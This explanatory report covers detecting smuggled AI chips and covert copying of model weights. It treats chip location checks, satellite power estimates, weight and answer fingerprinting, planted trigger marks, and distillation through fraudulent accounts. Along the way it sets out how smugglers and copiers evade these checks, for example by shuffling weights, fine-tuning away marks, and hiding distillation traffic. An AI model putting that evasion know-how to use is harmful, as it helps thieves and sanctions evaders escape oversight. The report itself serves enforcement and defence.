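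Public accounts of most of these cases don't make clear what started the investigation. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), listed the agency's usual sources: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies that report themselves, and inspections abroad. American officials have also secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once somebody repacks the servers.

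Outsiders got closer to the facts with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has not been charged in any of the cases above. Epoch describes how Bloomberg's reporters compared two totals. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued servers holding only about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

A letter from Senator Cotton's office adds that the company had near-empty offices and that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Some missing chips could be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, rather than in China, and an outsider might fail to count chips that are still boxed.

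Inspections don't always stop a diversion. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch's database leaves out attempts known to have failed, but it still includes the order's 2,400 chips.

### Estimating the total

No one has leaked smuggling records comparable to the *Angara*'s logs, so the number of chips smuggled into China is much less certain than the number of voyages that carried shells. The first detailed estimate, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

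That estimate relies largely on what Chinese sellers told reporters or advertised online. The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch uses similar inputs for 2024, with 38 to 150 sellers and between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The lowest pair gives about 8,000 chips, and the highest gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why the range is so wide. Advertisements add little precision, because sellers can exaggerate their stock and several may offer the same servers.

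Epoch also estimated the total from a list of alleged diversions, adjusted for those that nobody had noticed. It counts in H100-equivalents to compare different chip models, so a chip newer and faster than the H100 counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
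| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of it. Epoch discounts both and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It then divides the result by an assumed detection rate.

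This rate affects the result more than anything else. Epoch's median for this half of the model, 530,000, and its median detection rate of 25 per cent suggest that it counts roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents as real. If so, the total would be:

- 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent
- 520,000 at 25 per cent
- about 160,000 at 80 per cent

Epoch chose 25 per cent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, rather than from evidence on chip smuggling itself. Its report gives the upper end of the range as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

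The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch based much of its seller model on CNAS's. Epoch combines the two halves of its own study by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower range than either half alone. That would be justified if the errors in the two halves were independent, but both halves depend on the same few investigations and include some of the same cases.

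Customs searches reveal little when traders hide what they ship, even allowing for the uncertainty in these estimates. Chinese universities paid about $30,000 per chip, so Kondi's 50 shipments contained perhaps 440 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch's 466,000. By comparison, the satellite analysts caught about 70% of shell voyages, though Kondi wasn't trying to count everything and a search of more countries' data would find more.

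The whole estimated trade of 466,000 chips would also be a modest cargo, filling about 2,400 containers if every chip travelled in a boxed server. That is 8 per cent of the number of containers in the shell trade. Many chips travelled in other ways, and Epoch's list includes a college student who moved six.

### Finding the chips once they are running

A hidden cluster has to use electricity and get rid of heat, so satellite analysts have a second chance to find chips they missed in transit. Epoch AI tracks very large data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat.

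The estimate works roughly like this:

1. Analysts find the cooling units on the roof or beside the building, then count and measure them.
2. They multiply the number of units by the heat that a unit of that type and size can remove.
3. They subtract spare capacity and convert the remainder into the power available for computers.
4. They divide by the power that each server needs to get the greatest number of accelerators the site could run.

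According to Nvidia, a server with eight H100s uses up to 10.2 kW. The table assumes that each cooling unit removes 1.5 MW and that cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent to the servers' power use.

| Accelerators | Servers | Total power | Cooling units | What a satellite might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 1.7 MW | 1 or 2 | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 17 MW | About 10 | A data centre or medium-sized factory |
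| 100,000 | 12,500 | 166 MW | About 90 | Long rows of cooling units and a large substation |

Clusters become gradually easier to spot as they grow, with no exact threshold. On these figures, a cluster of a few thousand accelerators or fewer would blend in with ordinary buildings, since it uses only a few megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. A cluster of 10,000 would be noticeable mainly to someone who already suspected the site. A cluster of 100,000 would be very hard to hide, and construction would probably expose it months before the chips arrived.

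The servers that Shreya sent to Russia would use about 15 MW if they all ran at once. With four servers in each rack and three square metres per rack, they would need only about 830 square metres of floor, roughly the area of two basketball courts. Their owners could also divide them among several buildings. Nvidia's planning guide describes a milder version of this, in which a data centre with limited cooling spreads its servers over more floor space. Spreading out a cluster makes training one large model slower and harder, but matters much less for running many separate jobs.

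A company can install smuggled servers without building anything new, by replacing old ones in an existing data centre, and the outside may hardly change. Cryptocurrency mines, which are numerous in both Russia and Iran, are also good hiding places because they too are plain sheds full of computers and cooling fans. A cluster in North Korea might be more conspicuous, since little of the country has a reliable electricity supply. Even there, an image would show the power and cooling equipment but not whose chips it served.

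### Serial numbers and repairs

AI chips are in some ways easier to trace than artillery shells. Each server has an identifying number, so investigators can request a trace on a single machine instead of a production batch shared by thousands of relays. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680 Technical Guide* describes a code on the case that anyone can scan with a phone to find the server's service tag. If investigators had a clear photograph of one of the servers in Russia, Dell could probably identify the first buyer.

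Getting that photograph is the hard part because a server stays in a locked room for years. Smugglers can also remove labels, though the numbers stored in the electronics are harder to change.

A request for repairs could also reveal a server's location. Dell's guide lists replacement parts, technician visits within hours, and twice-yearly updates to the server's basic software. A customer in India who kept asking for parts to be sent to Moscow would attract attention. But the buyer can avoid contacting Dell by paying an independent repairer and keeping some servers for spares. Dell's call records show that customers mostly want help with software, which they can often get elsewhere. Losing Dell's support makes smuggled servers less reliable and more expensive to run, but rarely exposes them.

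### Measuring distance with signal delay

A more promising idea is to have the chips report their location. Satellite navigation is unsuitable for this, because somebody can feed a chip false coordinates just as a crew can falsify a ship's AIS position. Signal delay is much harder to fake, since no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A check has three steps:

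1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and calculates the greatest possible distance from the time that the exchange took.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the key shows which chip sent it. Suppose a company says a chip is in Mumbai, and a trusted server there gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Moscow, about 5,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 33 milliseconds. In practice it would take more than 50, since signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre and cables don't run straight.

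A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a reply that takes 60 milliseconds may come from Moscow or from a congested network in Mumbai.

The method is also imprecise over short distances. Dubai is about 240 km from the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, and light makes the round trip in 1.6 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays are often longer than that, so a check from Dubai could fail to distinguish a chip in Dubai from one in Bandar Abbas. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is good enough for export controls. It is good enough for detecting chips moved to Moscow, but less so for chips moved to Iran's coast.

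Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared delay-based checks with in-person, mail and video inspections and with inventory software. They also considered GPS and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only in-person inspections and delay-based checks met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions. In every one, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

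The checks could still miss some smugglers, because a chip can't respond if it is in a box or in a cluster without an internet connection. A missing response has to count as a warning, much like a gap in AIS, but both can have innocent causes. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips. If none of the diverted chips respond and 5 per cent of the others don't respond for ordinary reasons, then 59,500 chips fail the check, and only about one in six of those has been diverted. Inspectors would do better to look for whole sites that don't respond for months. More than a thousand servers that were sold in India and never responded after the sale would be a very good lead.

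### Location checks in law and in practice

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December.

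The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could accept "periodic" inspections instead of delay-based checks. Periodic inspections give a company time to move servers in or out before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the concern about advance warning is sound, since a few trucks could bring in enough servers to deceive an inspector.

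Companies already sell related services, and GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises one for detecting smuggling, though an advertisement isn't evidence of how well it works. The technology also doesn't cover chips already in use unless their owners install it, and the buyers of the servers in Russia have no reason to.

Chipmakers' main public objection is that the checks may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). His account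 makes the industry's claim harder to accept, but he is not a neutral witness, because he cosponsored the bill. A public trial on a few thousand exported chips would be better evidence than his account or the association's statement.

Nvidia also opposes building backdoors, kill switches or spyware into its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for "geofencing", which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but only partly answers the worry about backdoors, because code that replies to an outside server can have flaws whatever its purpose. Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to the United States, a risk that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises but does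 not quantify.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale and that a location means little without context. The first objection applies less to occasional checks than to constant tracking. The second is harder to answer, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a middleman with links to China. A location check can confirm that the chip hasn't left Singapore, but it can't show who is renting it.

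## Detecting covert transfers of model weights

Customs searches, satellite images and location checks detect physical objects. Model weights are files, so somebody can copy them to another country without a shipment or customs form, and the owner still has the original.

### One terabyte

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and its owner stores each one in a single byte:

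1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A portable drive of that size fits in a pocket. Sending the file over a one-gigabit connection, the speed of a fast home line, takes a little over two hours:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A thief could hide the transfer in ordinary traffic by sending the same file slowly. Spread over a month, it would take only about 3 megabits per second, roughly as much as one video stream. People often compress models to half a byte per parameter, which halves all these figures but somewhat reduces the models' quality.

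A transfer of model weights has to succeed only once, whereas the shell trade took more than 100 voyages. A thief who has copied the weights has no reason to come back until the owner trains a better model.

### What evidence remains

| Evidence | Who has it | When outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of who opened the files and what left the network | The owner | If the owner or a court publishes them |
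| Messages between the thief and the recipient | Both sides, and perhaps intelligence agencies | After a leak |
| An insider's account | Staff of the owner or the recipient | If the person talks to a reporter |
| Indictments and trial exhibits | Prosecutors | When a court unseals them |
| The computers that run the model | The recipient or a cloud company | Only if the cluster is large |
| The copied model | The recipient | If the recipient publishes it or sells access |

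The owner's logs are the best evidence, but someone needs a reason to search them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. He had uploaded them to a personal account over about a year, and Google found the uploads only when it later searched its records. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case involved technical documents rather than weights, and the public learned of it from the indictment. Leaked messages could reveal a theft sooner, but they would need the same checks as the files from the Alabuga drone factory.

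The computers that run a stolen model are also easy to hide. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so two servers can hold a one-terabyte model. Together they use about 20 kW, far too little for a satellite analyst to notice. A government that wants the model for a few hundred engineers or hackers doesn't need the much larger cluster required to serve millions of users.

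This leaves the copied model, the nearest counterpart to weapon debris. As with debris, outsiders can examine it only if it turns up somewhere they can reach. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the model Miqu-70B online, and the French developer Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later compared its weights with those of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, and confirmed that the leaked model derived from Llama 2.

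### Comparing weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. A fine-tuned model (one made by training an existing model further) keeps traces of the original's random starting numbers.

Zhu and colleagues look for these traces in the order of a model's internal units. The order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units together with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. In two unrelated models, the first unit of one therefore has no reason to resemble the first unit of the other. The test has three steps:

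1. Match each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best set of matches overall.
2. Check how closely the positions of the matched units agree.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce that much agreement.

Ten units would fall into the right order by chance only once in 3.6 million tries, and a real layer has thousands of units. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. One of the models had trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), over a third of the amount in Llama 2's original training. With only 69 related pairs, though, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 4 per cent.

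A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers developed a second test that starts by matching the units of the two models. Unlike the first test, it does not give exact probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the lists of numbers that two models use to represent the same tokens. They calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's lists with the other's. Related models need almost no rotation, or only a reordering, while the best rotation between unrelated models looks random. They tested their method against four others on one benchmark, including the method that Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* to accuse the Chinese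 company Huawei of reusing a rival's model.

| Method | Related models found, if 1% of unrelated models are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 37% |
| REEF | 63% |
| HuRef | 94% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 99% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | 100% |

The perfect score comes from the method's own developers. They acknowledge that some ways of disguising weights might evade it.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is also too high for searching a large collection. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that public platforms host hundreds of thousands of models. Checking a stolen model against 100,000 unrelated ones would produce about 1,000 false matches. Investigators would need a stricter threshold or a second test for every match.

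All these comparisons require both sets of weights, and only the owner has the weights of a closed model. A compact fingerprint could partly solve this. Zhang and colleagues reduce each weight matrix to one number that describes the distribution of its eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the patterns in the matrix. Shuffling the units or rescaling the matrix doesn't change the number. The fingerprint of an ordinary model with 80 layers would have 560 numbers, seven for each layer. An owner could publish those without releasing the model, and anyone could compare them with the fingerprint of a suspicious release.

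Such fingerprints seem to survive ordinary changes. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fingerprint stays similar after instruction tuning, compression and pruning (removing parts of the network). Deliberate evasion is harder to withstand, and a thief could learn from a published fingerprint what to change. *SELF* (2025) considers an attacker who knows exactly which matrices the fingerprint uses and retrains the copy to alter it. Any fingerprint meant to catch a government should have to withstand that kind of attack.

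### Comparing answers

If the recipient only sells access to a model, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the suspected original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. Send both models the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
2. Count how often the two models give the same next token.
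3. Repeat the comparison between the suspect and several unrelated "control" models.
4. Report a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose a suspect model gives the same token as the possible parent on 50 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 40 per cent. The gap of 10 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it.

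The researchers tested this on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches they reported were correct. With more prompts, they found more derived models but also reported more false matches, because some unrelated models resemble each other. When they used only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55 per cent in one set of models and below 10 per cent in the other.

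These results may not apply to a stolen frontier model. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to hide where the models came from. Zhang and Goldstein also cite evidence that models with different origins give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Even at the reported accuracy, 5 to 10 per cent of matches would be wrong. Analysts could use the matches to decide which models to examine more closely, but they would need stronger evidence to accuse a government of theft.

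An unusual skill or mistake that two models share is better evidence of copying than general similarity. In a case that Zhang and Goldstein describe, investigators compared Llama3-V and MiniCPM by asking about rare inscriptions on Chinese oracle bones. Few developers would have had the data to teach a model to read them.

### Planted marks

An owner can make stolen weights easier to identify by training the model to give a secret response to an odd trigger phrase. If a suspect model gives the same response to that phrase, it probably came from the owner's weights. The owner has to do this training before the theft and be able to query the suspect model.

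Further training can erase these marks. *PREE* (2025) reports that its marked models responded correctly to more than 92 per cent of triggers before fine-tuning and more than 50 per cent afterwards. For two earlier schemes, the rate fell almost to zero. A 50 per cent rate is still useful, because if an owner plants ten triggers and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing all ten is about one in 1,000. The real chance may be higher, since one round of training might erase many triggers together.

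*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks survived compression, and that most also survived fine-tuning on two public datasets. Such fine-tuning is a much milder test than the training on 750 billion tokens that the weight comparisons withstood. A government with a large cluster could train a stolen model for far longer.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters that it said it had trained from scratch. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which alleged that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

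For each layer, the paper measures how widely the numbers vary in four of the matrices in the model's attention mechanism. This gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. The paper then calculates how closely each curve correlates with its counterpart in another model. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

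Yoon and colleagues suggest that Huawei used "upcycling", in which developers copy the layers of a small model into a larger one and continue training. They found that the curves stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly made this way.

The correlation is suspicious but not conclusive. Each curve has one point per layer, and smooth curves with a few dozen points can correlate strongly by chance. The paper's broadest comparison covers 12 models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.9. Some pairs within the Qwen family also scored as high as 0.9. The method's later benchmark result makes the accusation more credible, but it doesn't show how reliable the method is for upcycled models after trillions of tokens of further training.

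Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports the lab's claim that it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

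That would also explain why Huawei's released code contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but code and weights are separate files, and a company can run borrowed code with weights it trained itself.

A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). An insider's account could be stronger evidence than the correlation if the person worked on the model and had documents to prove it. The HonestAGI analysis disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available.

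Outsiders could investigate this case unusually well because Huawei and Alibaba had both released their models' weights, so anyone could repeat the calculation or run a better test. Huawei would not have needed to steal Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, since it was public, and the dispute was about whether Huawei had been honest about its own model's origins. If a government secretly used weights from a closed developer, outsiders could examine neither model.

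### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. If the new model starts from its own random weights, comparing the two models' weights won't reveal the copying. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such models as independent.

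A model's owner is much more likely to notice distillation than theft, because the copier has to send the owner millions of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it made the connection |
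|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so few would have stood out by volume alone. Anthropic looked for groups of accounts that sent similar prompts about the same narrow skills. Some of DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in a coordinated pattern. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

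Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic hasn't published the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. OpenAI has its own logs, so its accusation provides some support, though it has a similar commercial interest.

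In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of Chinese companies accused of distillation and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. They advised developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would need.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The general accusation may still be true, but readers shouldn't rely on the list of models without further evidence.

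A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The article also criticises the agencies' suggestion that developers secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers, because wrongly suspected customers would receive worse answers without knowing it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's plans will worry China's AI companies much.

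### Open weights and rented computers

For many purposes, Russia, Iran and North Korea do not need to steal weights, because developers release them openly. Their engineers can use any openly released model once they have a copy, and downloading one from a public website is not a covert transfer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models is narrowing its gap with the United States. As open models improve, a stolen closed model offers less of an advantage.

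Open weights also make provenance tests harder to interpret. Finding that a Russian military system derived from Qwen or Llama would identify the original developer but not show whether a secret supplier was involved. It might at most show a breach of the model's licence. Nikolić and colleagues mention a report that somebody had used Llama 3.1 for military operations in violation of its licence.

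A government that has the weights but few chips could use a front company to rent chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia or the Gulf, then upload the model and use it from home. The chips would pass every location check. The cloud company's customer and payment records might show who was renting them, but outsiders rarely see those records, and they might name only the front company.

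Users can also reach closed models remotely without renting chips. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers there get around the restriction with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. An Iranian or North Korean user could hide in the same traffic.

### Verification or prevention

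Supporters of verification want to create evidence that outsiders could check. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later examine. Inspectors who had a stolen model's fingerprint could search these records for it. Whistleblowers could tell inspectors which building to search, and people inside secret programmes do sometimes come forward, as the person who leaked the first Alabuga files did.

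Shavit designed this approach for large training runs, and it is much less suited to detecting stolen weights. If a stolen model runs on two servers in a data centre with 12,500, inspectors who examine a random 1 per cent of the servers have only about a 2 per cent chance of examining at least one of the two. Governments also have to let the inspectors in, which Russia, Iran and North Korea are unlikely to do. Other countries could still require such records from cloud companies that might unknowingly host a stolen model.

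On the opposing view, only prevention at the source can work, because nobody can retrieve a copy once it has left. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and recommended that developers keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and let fewer people access them. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves those systems. Copying a terabyte would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, compared with about two hours at one gigabit per second, so security staff would have far more time to notice.

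Prevention can also fail. An employee with physical access and a pocket drive can avoid the network limit, and RAND concluded that defending against the most capable governments would take much more investment. The case for relying mainly on prevention is still strong when the recipient is a government that keeps the model to itself. Outside tests are more useful against companies, which usually have to publish a model or sell access to profit from it. Developers can make those tests easier by planting marks in a model before releasing it and giving a fingerprint of each closed model to an independent body.
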